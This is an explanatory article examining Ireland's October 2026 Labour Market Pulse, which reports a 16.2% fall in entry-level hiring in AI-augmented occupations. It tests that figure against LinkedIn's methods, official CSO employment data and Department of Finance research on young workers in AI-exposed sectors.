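# The October 2026 Irish Labour Market Pulse: entry-level hiring and AI talent

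## What is the Labour Market Pulse, and how does it measure hiring?

In October 2026 IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, published the 12th edition of its Labour Market Pulse with Microsoft and LinkedIn. They reported that entry-level hiring in "AI-augmented" occupations had fallen 16.2% in a year. They also ranked Ireland fourth in the world for the share of its LinkedIn members with the skills to build AI systems.

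Kitson (2026), in *Ireland ranks fourth globally for AI engineering talent*, written for the technology news site TechCentral.ie, led with Ireland's ranking, while the Irish Times led with the fall in hiring in *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026). Later in the article, Kitson reports that the publishers saw no clear evidence that the wider slowdown in hiring fell mainly on entry-level jobs or on the jobs most exposed to AI. Whether these results conflict depends a good deal on what LinkedIn counts as a hire and which jobs it calls entry-level or augmented.

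The series began as a quarterly set of infographics. The fourth edition, which Irish Tech News covered in *Hiring Rates in Irish Jobs Market now Exceeding Pre-Pandemic Levels*, dealt with July to September 2021, when hiring was recovering from the pandemic and one in seven job advertisements offered remote work. On its series page, *Labour Market Pulse*, IDA Ireland describes the audience as decision-makers in business, academia and government, and adds that people considering a new job can look up which roles and skills are in demand. Each edition pairs recent hiring figures with a theme, and the series covered remote work, digital skills and green skills before AI. It is no longer quarterly, as edition 8 came out in April 2023 and edition 12 three and a half years later.

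Editions 8, 10 and 12 are about AI, each with a different focus. Edition 8, IDA Ireland's *Labour Market Pulse* (2023), examined how many people in Ireland had AI skills, which sectors they worked in, and how few of them were women. It did not cover generative AI, though ChatGPT had been out for five months. It cited a World Economic Forum prediction that AI would create 97 million new jobs by 2025 and cause no net job losses.

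Edition 10, from about 2024, was entirely about generative AI. In its press release, *Labour Market Pulse reveals generative AI will enhance productivity & Ireland's competitiveness*, IDA Ireland reported that 60% of Generation X (born 1965 to 1980), 56% of millennials and 52% of Generation Z worked in occupations that the technology could "complement or transform". It presented these shares as good news, with older workers standing to gain the most. It also reported that this group included 72% of occupations in technology, information and media, and 70% of roles in financial services. Edition 12 tracked actual hiring in one of the classes of occupation behind those shares, with separate figures for entry-level jobs, and the results were no longer all positive.

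None of the three publishers is neutral. IDA sells Ireland to investors. An opinion piece in The Irish Times, *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks* (2026), describes its role as helping the 1,800 multinationals already in Ireland to expand there and attracting the next round of AI investment. IDA Ireland's *Ireland's extraordinary talent*, a page for investors, cites a finding that access to talent was a factor for 47% of investors who chose Ireland, against 29% for other locations. A high place in a talent ranking therefore helps IDA sell the country, as its chief executive, Michael Lohan, more or less said when edition 12 came out. In Kitson's report, he calls fourth place "a powerful signal to investors". Microsoft sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, which sells recruitment software and online courses. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026), published in January,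 contains both a passage headed "Sluggish hiring is not AI's fault" and an advertisement for the company's "AI-driven Hiring products".

Still, the publishers report findings that they would presumably rather not have, which makes those findings easier to believe. *Hiring slowed year-on-year in October, IDA report finds* (Irish Times, 2022) cites a 12.7% drop reported in the December 2022 edition. The next edition put hiring in February 2023 at 34.7% below the year before. Besides the 16.2% figure, edition 12 reported signs of a sharper pullback in junior recruitment in software engineering and data analysis, and said that AI's role was unclear. The publishers' commentary calls for more caution. They explained the 34.7% fall by saying that employees "appear to choose stability over change", which may be right but is also the most favourable explanation available.

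### From a profile update to a hiring rate

LinkedIn counts a hire when a member adds a new employer to their profile in the same month as the job's start date. It then divides the month's hires by its total number of members in the country. IDA Ireland printed that definition in edition 8, and LinkedIn used nearly the same wording in January 2026. A graduate's first job and a bank manager's move to another bank both count as hires, but a promotion does not, because the employer stays the same.

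As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ireland has 2,000,000 members and 20,000 of them start with a new employer in September, which is a hiring rate of 1%. A year later there are 2,100,000 members and 19,600 hires, so the rate is 0.933%. The year-on-year change is 0.933 divided by 1, minus 1, or −6.7%.

That is also the real figure Kitson gives for Ireland in September 2026, but in the invented example hires fell by only 2%, and membership growth caused the rest of the drop. Membership growth doesn't make the rate misleading if new members change jobs as often as old ones, because a larger membership should then produce more hires. But if many new members rarely update their profiles, the rate falls even when hiring is steady. It is hard to tell how much this affects the Irish rate, because IDA gave Irish membership as over two million in both edition 8 and edition 10. LinkedIn's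 own count of members worldwide rose from 950 million in August 2023 to 1.3 billion in January 2026.

Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes seasonal effects, which are large in hiring, but it also makes each result depend on hiring a year earlier. According to Kitson, the LinkedIn hiring rate in September 2026 was down 11.3% in the UK and 18.1% in Germany, so Ireland's 6.7% fall looks mild and Germany's looks the worst. But when LinkedIn compared October 2025 with October 2019, before the pandemic, the UK was down 25% and Germany 17%. A small fall this year may follow a large one last year, and a country where hiring held up for longer has further to fall. For the longer comparison, LinkedIn used a three-month trailing average to smooth out monthly jumps, so a September figure calculated that way would also include July and August.

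Employment can rise while the hiring rate falls. Germany's federal statistical office, Destatis, has tested LinkedIn's indicator against official records, and its *LinkedIn Hiring Rate* notes that the rate measures people entering new jobs, not people leaving work. In Ireland, employment reached 2.84 million in the second quarter of 2026, 1% more than a year earlier, but by September the hiring rate was down. Both can happen if fewer people quit, because employers then have fewer positions to fill.

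LinkedIn also gives jobs a level of seniority, and entry-level hiring means hiring into the junior end of that scale, regardless of the person's age. A forty-five-year-old who retrains and joins a firm as a junior developer is an entry-level hire. Someone who moves from one junior post to another also counts, so entry-level hiring can fall because juniors are changing jobs less often, even if the same number of graduates find work.

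The line between entry-level and experienced hiring is less clear than it should be. LinkedIn compares the two in its January report without explaining how it separates them, and employers use titles like "associate" for quite different stages of a career. LinkedIn also studies entry-level hiring in the UK, where in June 2026 it began a joint project with a government unit that studies AI and work. The project's first brief is the UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026). The partners focus on junior jobs because entry-level hiring affects the supply of skilled workers for years afterwards.

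### Augmented, disrupted and insulated occupations

The class names come from LinkedIn's own economists. In August 2023, *Preparing the Workforce for Generative AI* (Kimbrough and Carpanelli, 2023) set out a way to sort occupations by how many of their skills generative AI could take over. It lists "replicable" skills that generative AI could probably perform, such as writing, translation, data analysis and programming languages. It also lists "complementary" skills, such as leadership, negotiation, problem-solving and oral presentations, which the economists thought only people could perform and which would go well with the technology.

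To start the lists, the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 in February 2023 for the top 100 skills that AI can perform very well and the top 100 that only humans can currently perform. They matched the answers to LinkedIn's catalogue of about 38,000 skills, added skills that a similarity score placed close to those, and reviewed the results by hand. As an outside check, they trained a model on three measures of AI exposure from academic research and used it to score every skill in the catalogue. The final lists contain more than 500 replicable skills and more than 800 complementary ones, so the great majority of skills in the catalogue are on neither list.

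LinkedIn then decides which skills belong to each occupation. It ranks the skills that members list on their profiles using TF-IDF, a formula from text search that gives a skill a high score in an occupation when many people there list it and few people elsewhere do. *LinkedIn data*, a methodology note on the OECD's AI website, describes the second part of the formula as a weight that approaches 1 for skills unique to particular occupations. This keeps skills that everybody claims from filling the list, but it may slightly underrate skills like teamwork, which people claim in every occupation and which are on the complementary list. The top-ranked skills become the occupation's core skills. Kimbrough and Carpanelli say there are 100 core skills in their main text and 30 in their appendix.

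Data analysts are one of Kimbrough and Carpanelli's examples, and made-up counts can show how the method works. Say 12 of an analyst's 30 core skills are replicable, 8 are complementary and 10 are neither. The replicable share is then 40% and the complementary share is 27%. LinkedIn compares each share with the median for that measure. If the medians are 30% and 20%, data analysts are above both, which makes the occupation *augmented*. If only four of the 30 skills were complementary, that share would be 13%, below the median, and the occupation would be *disrupted*. Kimbrough and Carpanelli put language translators in this group. An occupation below the median on replicable skills is *insulated*, however many complementary skills it has. Their example is estate agents, who might let AI write the description of a house but still have to deal with the buyers.

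The prediction for the augmented class is that AI will compute and interpret the metrics, leaving analysts more time to influence colleagues and manage stakeholders. That may happen, but the calculation doesn't account for demand. If each analyst gets through twice the work, an employer might want more analysts because analysis costs less, or might need half as many. The word "augmented" suggests more hiring, but jobs in this class could see either outcome.

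Because the cut-off is the median, about half of all occupations will always be above it for replicable skills and about half below, no matter how good AI gets. If every replicable share in the economy doubled overnight, each occupation would stay on the same side of the median. Kimbrough and Carpanelli acknowledge that the classes are relative. An insulated occupation is less exposed than most others, but it could still be quite exposed in a period of fast progress.

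*Ireland's edge*, IDA Ireland's article for edition 10, explains the scheme to Irish readers slightly differently. It defines disrupted roles as those with more replicable skills than complementary ones. By that rule the invented data analysts, with 12 replicable skills and 8 complementary ones, would be disrupted, while by the median rule they are augmented. IDA was probably just simplifying, but anyone who has read only the article will misunderstand what an "AI-augmented occupation" is. The article also describes the disrupted class as an opportunity to hand routine tasks to AI, which the word "disrupted" doesn't suggest.

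Kimbrough and Carpanelli placed 54% of US LinkedIn users in accommodation and food services in augmented occupations in 2023, compared with 41% in technology, information and media. They classed electrical and mechanical engineers as augmented, and office managers and legal assistants as disrupted. If the Irish figures for 2026 use a similar classification, a drop in "AI-augmented" hiring may include many people who work in hotels. LinkedIn classifies occupations, not the AI-augmented "sectors" mentioned in The Irish Times headline, so a data analyst in a hospital is in the same class as one in a bank.

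Combining the classes with seniority, as the publishers did in edition 12, raises a further problem. The scheme gives everyone in an occupation the same class, from trainee to head of department. Yet Kimbrough and Carpanelli themselves observe that people starting out tend to be in roles heavy on replicable skills such as writing and analytics, and have not yet built up the leadership and negotiating skills that complement AI. Data analysts are classed as augmented partly because of stakeholder management, which is mostly done by senior analysts. A junior analyst who spends the week cleaning data and drafting reports may have a job much more like those in the disrupted class. So a steeper fall for juniors in augmented occupations would not be very surprising if employers were handing such work to AI, and the label "augmented" should not count as evidence against that explanation.

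Edition 12 still uses the word "augmented", but it is unclear whether LinkedIn still bases the term on the 2023 lists. Kimbrough and Carpanelli designed the scheme to be dynamic and expected results to change as AI and occupations did. If LinkedIn has revised the lists, an occupation could have changed class between editions 10 and 12 without any change in the work. The problem seems worse if LinkedIn has not revised them, because the classes then reflect a February 2023 assessment of AI, made by two economists with an early chatbot, that listed problem-solving as something only people could do.

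### Limits of the LinkedIn data

The site has more than two million members in a country of about five and a half million people, but membership is voluntary and leans towards office and professional work. In a footnote to edition 8, IDA Ireland acknowledged that the results depend on which occupations are well represented on the site and how members use it, and that the analysis did not correct for either. A plasterer's apprentice or a care assistant may have no profile. The entry-level figures leave out young people who start in those jobs but include most of those who join a software company or an accountancy firm.

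The best test of how much this matters in practice comes from Germany, where Destatis compared the LinkedIn hiring rate with Federal Employment Agency records of every new job subject to social security contributions. Month-to-month changes in the two series had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is good for data not collected for this purpose, although the correlation is probably inflated because both series rise and fall with the seasons. The match was closest in information and communication, the sector most relevant to software and data jobs, and poor in construction, mining and education.

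Destatis also found that LinkedIn's hiring rate rose much faster than the official series between 2016 and 2021. It suggests this is because LinkedIn's users are not a random sample of workers and change jobs more often than most. Such a membership could well exaggerate a downturn too. Even after Destatis removed the long-run trend, LinkedIn's figures differed from the official ones by 3.4 percentage points on average. The error may differ in Ireland, where a much larger share of the population is on LinkedIn, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a gap of one or two points between two LinkedIn figures.

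Read literally, the definition also misses members who update their profiles late. Someone who starts work in September but doesn't edit the profile until November isn't counted as a hire in either month. This makes the hiring rate consistently too low. The year-on-year change is unaffected as long as the share of members who update promptly stays the same, but that share might change, because people who feel unsure of a new job may wait until probation ends to announce it. Other firms that build statistics from online profiles try to correct for this. *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), from the American company Revelio Labs, describes separate steps for reporting lags and for sampling weights, which adjust for groups that are over- or under-represented online.

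Because Ireland is small, the publishers' figures for single occupations, such as software engineers or data analysts, are much less reliable than those for all augmented occupations together. In the invented example of 20,000 hires a month, or 60,000 a quarter, suppose a third are in augmented occupations and a quarter of those are entry-level. That leaves 5,000 hires. Chance alone would typically move the year-on-year change in a count of that size by about 2%, so a double-digit fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If 100 of the 5,000 are junior data analysts, chance would typically move their number by about 14%. Even that estimate assumes that employers decide independently and hire one person at a time. In Ireland, a few multinationals do much of the graduate recruitment in technology, and any one of them can cancel a whole intake at once, so the swings could be larger.

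Finally, the classes describe what AI could do in an occupation, and LinkedIn assigns them without checking whether anyone there uses it. Separate figures on use do not fill this gap. In the United States, LinkedIn measures adoption by the share of members who list AI skills, which is closer to a count of specialists than of users. It found 3% on average and 10% in engineering. Microsoft's survey for Ireland, which Kitson also reports, found that 63% of workers use AI tools at work, but that figure covers the whole workforce. LinkedIn counts the hiring of an "AI-augmented" data analyst the same way whether the firm has never paid for an AI tool or has rebuilt its analytics team around one.

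## What exactly fell by 16 per cent?

The 16.2% fall applies only to entry-level hiring in augmented occupations and compares April to June 2026 with the same months of 2025. Kitson reports it alongside three other year-on-year changes, two of them for September.

| | Period in 2026 | All hiring | Entry-level hiring | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | September | −6.7% | −8.3% | 1.6 points |
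| AI-augmented occupations | April to June | −10.8% | −16.2% | 5.4 points |

Kitson gives no figures for disrupted occupations or for insulated ones, which would be the natural comparison. If junior hiring in insulated occupations such as estate agency also fell five points further than hiring overall, employers had probably become less willing to hire juniors in general, and the gap in augmented occupations would have little to do with AI.

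A 16.2% fall in hiring is also different from a 16.2% fall in jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts and normally hires 30 a year to replace those who leave or move up. If it cuts hiring by 16.2%, to about 25, and 30 still leave or move up, it ends the year with 95 juniors, or 5% fewer. If only 25 do so because the job market is quiet, it still has 100. In both cases, graduates looking for a first job have five fewer openings.

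Hiring in a sector can rise while hiring in augmented occupations falls. In January 2026, LinkedIn's overall hiring rate for Ireland was down 7.2%, but hiring in financial services was up 5.9%, according to The Irish Times' *Dip in recruitment less stark here than in other European markets*. By edition 10's count, generative AI could complement or transform 70% of roles in financial services. The Irish Times' story of 14 October could therefore mislead someone who read only its headline, which used the word "sectors", and the line beneath it about the "risk posed by advent of new technology". They would probably conclude that technology companies or banks had cut junior hiring by a sixth because of AI. The line about risk also goes further than the publishers did, who said that AI's role was unclear.

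### Juniors and everyone else

The 10.8% fall in hiring in augmented occupations includes entry-level hires, so comparing it with the 16.2% fall in entry-level hiring understates the gap between entry-level and experienced hires. Separating the two groups requires the entry-level share of hires, which Kitson doesn't report. If that share was 25% in the second quarter of 2025, 250 of every 1,000 hires were entry-level and 750 were not. A year later, the total would be 892, made up of about 210 entry-level hires and 682 others. The number of other hires would have fallen by about 9%, and the entry-level share would have slipped from 25% to 23.5%.

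On that assumption, the gap between juniors and everyone else is about seven percentage points, not 5.4. It would be six points if 10% of hires were entry-level and nine if 40% were. The entry-level share of hires fell by about 6% of its starting value, whatever that value was, because this result depends only on the ratio of the two published figures. Membership growth doesn't affect it either, provided LinkedIn divided both counts by the same number of members. That makes it more reliable than the 16.2%, which new members who never update their profiles could have inflated.

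In the same example, junior hires fell by about 40, from 250. If they had fallen by 9%, as experienced hires did, the drop would have been 22 or 23. So more than half of the headline fall matches a decline among experienced candidates in the same occupations, which leaves about seven of the 16 percentage points to be explained by something specific to juniors.

Chance probably doesn't account for those seven points. With the invented counts from earlier, 20,000 hires in augmented occupations in a quarter and 25 per cent of them entry-level, chance would typically move the gap between juniors and others by about two points if employers made their decisions independently. For September, with 20,000 hires in the whole market and the same entry-level share, the gap works out at 2.1 points, which chance could easily produce, so the publishers were right not to emphasise it.

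The seven-point gap is less certain than this calculation implies, for two reasons. First, Irish hiring decisions aren't independent, because a handful of multinationals hire graduates in batches. Second, the publishers could look at several classes of occupation and levels of seniority, and they presumably singled out the gap that worried them most. The largest of several noisy gaps will usually look larger than it really is.

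Even a real gap might not mean that any employer had come to prefer experienced staff. The augmented class includes both data analysts and hotel workers, and some occupations hire a much larger share of juniors than others. Suppose the 1,000 hires divide equally between technical occupations, where 175 of 500 are entry-level, and all other occupations, where 75 of 500 are. If technical hiring falls by 24.3% and other hiring rises by 2.7%, with juniors and seniors affected equally within each group, overall hiring falls by 10.8% and entry-level hiring by 16.2%, as the publishers reported. The gap in this example arises entirely because entry-level hires were concentrated in technical occupations. To rule this out, LinkedIn would have to compare juniors with seniors within individual occupations.

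### Why the wider market looks different

The publishers found no clear evidence that the slowdown was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI, or that it disproportionately affected entry-level recruitment. At first sight, this seems to conflict with the 16.2% fall.

For juniors, averaging is enough to reconcile the two. Suppose augmented occupations account for a third of all hires and a third of entry-level hires. Suppose also that juniors in those occupations did 5.4 points worse than the class as a whole, while juniors elsewhere did no worse than their seniors. The market-wide gap would then be a third of 5.4, or 1.8 points, close to the 1.6 Kitson reports. The third is a guess, so the close match is partly luck, but a small market-wide gap is roughly what one would expect if juniors were losing ground only in augmented occupations.

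So a small overall gap is weak evidence that juniors are safe. PPC Land's *LinkedIn data shows EU hiring at 26% below 2019*, an article on a trade news site, reports LinkedIn figures in which entry-level hiring across the EU and UK tracked the overall rate. It concludes that this rules out a simple story of junior roles being eliminated. The figures do rule out a collapse of junior hiring across the board, but not a collapse in a few occupations. The Irish figures are an example of how an average could hide one.

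The claim about exposed jobs is harder to check because the figures cover different periods. Hiring in augmented occupations fell by 10.8% in the second quarter, while hiring in the whole market fell by 6.7% in September. The gap suggests that the fall was concentrated in exposed jobs, but the whole market may have been weaker in spring, as it was in the UK. LinkedIn's UK hiring rate was down 10% on the year in January, according to PPC Land, 14% in April, according to the UK government's brief with LinkedIn, and 11.3% in September. The Irish rate was down 7.2% in January and 6.7% in September. If it dipped as much in between as the UK rate did, hiring in the whole Irish market was down about 9% in the second quarter.

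If the market was down 9%, again with a third of hires in augmented occupations, hiring in all other occupations would have been down about 8%. The publishers could fairly call a difference of under three points from the augmented class unclear. If the market was down only 7%, the other occupations were down about 5%, less than half as much as the augmented ones. The publishers' statement would then look generous, unless hiring had held up well in disrupted occupations, which are also highly exposed to AI and would offset the fall in the augmented class. The British pattern makes the 9% case somewhat more likely, though one spring in one country is limited evidence.

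The two gaps in the table also come from different parts of the recruitment year, one from a single month and the other from a quarter. This makes it harder to interpret the 3.8-point difference between them (5.4 minus 1.6) as an extra penalty for juniors in augmented occupations. Many graduate programmes in Ireland start in September, so the entry-level figure for that month includes a large group of new graduates who are mostly missing from April to June. If employers kept their graduate programmes going but stopped hiring juniors during the rest of the year, September would look better than spring in every occupation, augmented or not.

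The most reliable comparison in the table is between 16.2% and 10.8%, because both figures cover the same months and occupations. The more striking doubling from 8.3% to 16.2% combines differences between occupations and between seasons.

### Ireland, the UK and Germany

Hiring fell less in Ireland than in the UK (11.3%) or Germany (18.1%) in September. In January, too, LinkedIn had found the Irish decline softer than in any other European market. The Irish Times reported falls of 16.3% in Italy, 16.8% in the Netherlands and 17.7% in France. With two readings eight months apart, Ireland's position is unlikely to have been a one-month accident. Cara O'Leary, LinkedIn's country manager for Ireland, called the country "more resilient" than many of its European peers, and Kitson uses the same word for the September results.

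"Resilient" describes the pace of decline, though, not the level of hiring, and Irish hiring had already dropped by more than a third in the year to February 2023. Applying the falls reported for September 2026 to LinkedIn's October 2025 levels (25% below 2019 in the UK and 17% below in Germany) puts hiring about 33% below 2019 in the UK and about 32% below in Germany. This calculation is rough because the months don't line up exactly and LinkedIn smoothed the older figures, but Germany's steep fall over the year seems to have brought it roughly level with the UK, relative to 2019. Without the same long comparison for Ireland, the data show that Irish hiring was falling more slowly in 2026, but not whether it was healthier.

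The comparison also doesn't cover juniors separately, so it doesn't show whether Ireland is outperforming Germany in entry-level hiring. In the UK, the government's brief found that junior hiring, averaged across industries, closely followed hiring at all levels of seniority. Ireland's September result was similar, with entry-level hiring falling by only 1.6 points more than hiring overall.

### Software engineers and data analysts

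The publishers saw signs that junior hiring had fallen more sharply in software engineering and data analysis, though Kitson reports no percentages for either. This is the most informative of the Irish results on juniors because it concerns specific occupations rather than a class containing hundreds of them. If hiring fell further for junior software engineers than for senior ones, the mix of occupations can't explain that gap. The result is also the least reliable, because the counts for single occupations must be small.

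The much larger UK market offers a partial check. LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK*, a summary of the same brief, reports that hiring fell in 30 of the 38 entry-level occupations that LinkedIn tracks. The steepest falls were among accountants (29%), graphic designers (28%) and software engineers (27%), while entry-level hiring grew in sales and customer-facing roles. British hiring as a whole fell 14%, so entry-level software hiring fell about twice as fast. The weakness in junior software hiring is evidently not confined to Ireland or due only to the plans of a few companies in Dublin.

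The UK government's brief, however, reports no clear pattern in hiring across seniority in general. Some of the biggest declines were in roles where AI's capabilities had grown, but hiring for those roles was down at every level of seniority. This is how the invented example of technical and other occupations would look in real data, with software hiring weak for everyone and juniors suffering more in total because so many of them apply for software jobs. The brief adds that employers are likely to favour experienced candidates, particularly where a role has more applicants than it needs, but it does not present this as something LinkedIn had measured.

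The Irish publishers may have detected something that the British brief did not, or the Irish figures may be noisier. The British result makes noise a more likely explanation for part of the gap. A fall limited to junior roles in two Irish occupations would be easier to believe if it appeared again in the third and fourth quarters, when the data include the graduate intakes.

The publishers said it remained unclear how far AI was driving the pullback. Hiring rates alone could hardly make it clearer, since a cancelled graduate intake produces no new profiles whether the firm cancelled it because an AI tool now writes the routine code or because a customer cut its budget. The UK government's brief likewise describes the falls in roles where AI has improved as "not yet causal evidence".

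The Irish Labour Market Pulse also uses the CSO's Labour Force Survey, which includes people without LinkedIn accounts, and again finds weaker outcomes for younger workers in some sectors, particularly ICT services.

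## Do official Irish figures show young workers losing ground?

For the Labour Force Survey, the Central Statistics Office (CSO) samples 32,500 households every three months and uses their answers for the official estimate of employment, according to the CSO's *Employment Trends in Ireland*. Because the CSO chooses the households, a plasterer's apprentice with no LinkedIn profile is as likely to appear in the sample as a software developer.

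The CSO counts people in work and groups them by age, while LinkedIn counts new hires and groups them by seniority. A 28-year-old team leader is therefore a young worker in the CSO's figures but not an entry-level hire in LinkedIn's. Because a cut in recruitment lowers employment slowly, the 16.2% fall in entry-level hiring could be real and still barely show in a year's official statistics. The Pulse does report some effect in those statistics, mainly in ICT (information and communication technology) services.

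### Employment in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, 2.84 million people in Ireland had a job, the highest number on record at that point. That was 21,000 more than a year earlier, an increase of about 0.7% (Waterford News & Star, *Number of people employed increased by 21,000 in Q2 2026*). The labour force, which includes both people with jobs and people looking for work, grew by 1.1%. The employment rate for people aged 15 to 64 fell from 74.7% to 74.3%, and the unemployment rate rose from 4.8% to 5.1%.

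The third quarter looks much better. The CSO's *Labour Force Survey Quarter 3 2026* (2026) reports that 2,884,100 people were in work, up 2.1% from a year earlier, and that the number of unemployed people fell 3.1%. The employment rate was 75.4%. The Irish Times' *State's labour force reaches 'record high' of 3m people* (2026) gives the rate as 74.7% and calls it a slight decline, but 74.7% was the rate in the third quarter of 2025, so the newspaper probably used the wrong year's figure. LinkedIn's hiring rate was still down 6.7% in September.

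Employment growth is unlikely to have tripled in three months. The CSO also counts employees using payroll records instead of a sample. The Connaught Telegraph's *Employment rose in February, CSO finds* (2026) reports that this count grew 2.3% in the year to February 2026. The payroll count excludes the self-employed, but its growth rate is much closer to the survey's autumn figure than to its spring one, so the survey may well have understated growth in the second quarter. An error of one percentage point for the whole country would imply far larger errors for young people in a single industry.

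### Youth employment and unemployment

The employment rate fell more for young people than for the working-age population as a whole in the year to the second quarter. The CSO reports that the rate for 15- to 24-year-olds fell by 1.5 percentage points, from 46.7% to 45.2%, while the rate for everyone aged 15 to 64 fell by 0.4 points. The CSO's *Labour Force Survey Quarter 3 2025* shows a larger earlier fall in the youth employment rate, from 50.9% to 47.5% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, and a rise in youth unemployment from 11.5% to 14.1%.

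In the second quarter of 2026, youth unemployment was 13.2%, against 4.2% for people aged 25 to 74. The youth rate leaves out students who aren't looking for a job. Combined with the employment rate, it implies that of every 100 people aged 15 to 24, about 45 had a job, seven were looking for one and 48 were doing neither, many of them because they were studying. The share of young people not in education, employment or training fell from 14.3% in 2015 to 6.1% in 2025, as The Irish Times (2026) reports. The equivalent British rate is 12.8%.

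These figures are not a good test of AI's effect. The CSO points out that young people often combine part-time work with study, typically in accommodation, food and retail, and that their employment is more sensitive to the economic cycle. A falling employment rate among 15- to 24-year-olds could easily come from cafés cutting weekend shifts. The youth figures also exclude the many graduates who are still trying to start a career after they turn 25. A cybersecurity graduate who works in a shop because no security firm replied counts as employed, so the figures miss some of the people who have lost most.

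Unsteady figures limit what we can learn from the next age group, 25 to 34. The Irish Times reports 31,800 unemployed people of that age in the second quarter of 2026, down from more than 38,000 in the first, and suggests the data may contain some statistical noise. Unemployment in this group is unlikely to have fallen by a sixth in three months while LinkedIn's hiring rate was also falling.

More recent estimates look better for the young. The CSO's *Monthly Unemployment November 2026* (2026) puts youth unemployment at 11.7%, compared with 3.6% for people aged 25 to 74. The first estimate of the youth rate a year earlier was 13.4%, according to Osborne, in *Youth unemployment remains nearly three times higher than national rate*. But the October and November 2026 figures are forecasts, which the CSO will revise when it has new survey results. Such revisions can be large. For example, the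 CSO has cut its estimate of the overall rate for November 2025 from 4.9% to 4.6%. If it revised the youth rate in the same proportion, the 13.4% would now be about 12.6%, and the rate would have fallen by roughly one point over the year instead of nearly two. Even the smaller improvement doesn't fit the idea that young people in general keep losing ground.

### The Department of Finance's exposure groups

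The figures can be used to study AI's effects only if they separate work exposed to AI from other work. Ireland's Department of Finance tried to do this in *AI and the Irish labour market* in February 2026, and one of its economists, Hrynczuk (2026), presented updated results at a conference in May. His slides, *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland*, also explain the method.

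The Department gives each occupation two scores. One measures exposure, meaning how far AI could do or change the work, and follows an index that the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021. The other adjusts exposure for complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to support the person in the job instead of replacing them, and follows work by the International Monetary Fund. For example, AI can handle much of the language work of barristers and telephone salespersons, both on the Department's chart, but a court still needs a barrister to answer for the case. Splitting the scores at their medians produces four groups of occupations, and the group with high exposure and low complementarity is most at risk.

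The Department's scheme is close to LinkedIn's, which also uses medians. The lists of occupations surely differ in detail, but LinkedIn's augmented occupations resemble the Department's group with high exposure and high complementarity, and its disrupted occupations resemble the group most at risk. The Pulse's 16.2% therefore concerns jobs that the Department would regard as the safer group of exposed occupations, so the two sets of results support each other less than they might seem to.

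For employment growth, the Department uses sectors instead of occupations and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. The high-risk sectors are those with the greatest concentration of at-risk jobs, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs*. They include technology, financial services, insurance, law, accounting and retail, while construction and healthcare are low-risk, according to *Entry-level tech and finance workers in Ireland are losing their jobs* (Munis, 2026). Because everyone in a sector gets the same label, a cook in a bank's canteen counts as high-risk and a hospital's payroll clerk as low-risk. This probably makes the groups look more alike than the underlying occupations are.

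The February paper compares 2023 with 2025, and Reuters reports the paper's growth rates for the three groups. In the update, Hrynczuk compares the average for the four quarters from April 2023 to March 2024 with the average for the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Employment growth | All ages, February paper | All ages, May update | Ages 15–29, May update |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk sectors | about 4% | 1.5% | −4.3% |
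| Medium-risk sectors | 4.5% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Low-risk sectors | 6.25% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Whole economy | – | 4.5% | 2.4% |

High-risk sectors grew most slowly in both versions, but the other two groups swapped places. If AI were holding back employment in proportion to exposure, medium-risk sectors should fall between the other two. They did in February, though only half a point ahead of the high-risk group, but by May they were growing fastest. Growth in both groups moved by two points or more within a few months, even though the periods compared largely overlap, so the results must depend a good deal on the exact dates or on which firms belong to which sector. The CSO changed its classification of industries in the first quarter of 2026, the last quarter in the update, which may have moved some firms from one group to another.

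The age pattern is more convincing. In high-risk sectors, employment of 15- to 29-year-olds grew 5.8 percentage points less than employment as a whole. In medium-risk and low-risk sectors, young workers did slightly better than average. Healy reports in *AI is coming for young Irish people's jobs* that the February paper found the same pattern, with employment growing faster for young people than for older people where exposure was low. A general reluctance to employ young people, or a fall in their number in Ireland, would have shown up in every risk group.

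### The fall in technology

Most of the attention in February went to technology. According to Munis, the Department found that employment of 15- to 29-year-olds in the sector fell by 20% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of 30- to 59-year-olds rose by 12%. Gizmodo gives the fall as more than 20%.

In the same paper, young employment across all high-risk sectors fell by only 1%. A 20% fall in technology would produce that on its own if one in twenty of the young people in high-risk sectors worked in technology. The true share is almost certainly higher, in which case the other high-risk sectors, taken together, employed more young people in 2025 than in 2023. If the share was 15%, for example, young employment in the others grew by a little over 2%. The paper's finding about young people in AI-exposed work is therefore largely about young people in ICT. The Department more or less acknowledges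 this, writing that the effects appeared among younger workers "in particular in the ICT sector", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Ireland and younger workers 'most exposed' to AI impact on jobs* (2026).

By May the fall was steeper. In Hrynczuk's chart, which indexes employment to 100 in the first quarter of 2023, 15- to 29-year-olds in ICT stood at 62.5 three years later, a drop of 37.5%. Employment among people aged 30 to 59 had risen to 108.3, and the sector as a whole had barely shrunk, to 98.4. These figures imply that under-30s went from somewhat more than a fifth of the sector's workforce to about a seventh.

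The 37.5% fall in the number of people under 30 working in ICT is far too large to be chance. The CSO samples roughly one in 60 of Ireland's two million or so households. If half of those take part, each person in the data represents about 120 people. If 36,000 people under 30 work in ICT, the survey reaches about 300 of them, and chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 8% between one quarter and another. A change of that size in a single quarter's figure from one year to the next would therefore mean little. If 200,000 young people work in the high-risk group as a whole, chance would move that estimate by some 3% between single quarters, and perhaps 2% between four-quarter averages. The group's 1% fall in February therefore can't be distinguished from zero, and its 4.3% fall in May is probably real but not certain.

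The CSO's new industry classification is a more serious concern for the 62.5 figure, which comes from the first quarter that used it. The change can't explain the February result, because those data end in 2025. To account for the 62.5, it would also have had to move firms with unusually young staff out of the sector, since the number of older workers there rose over the same three years.

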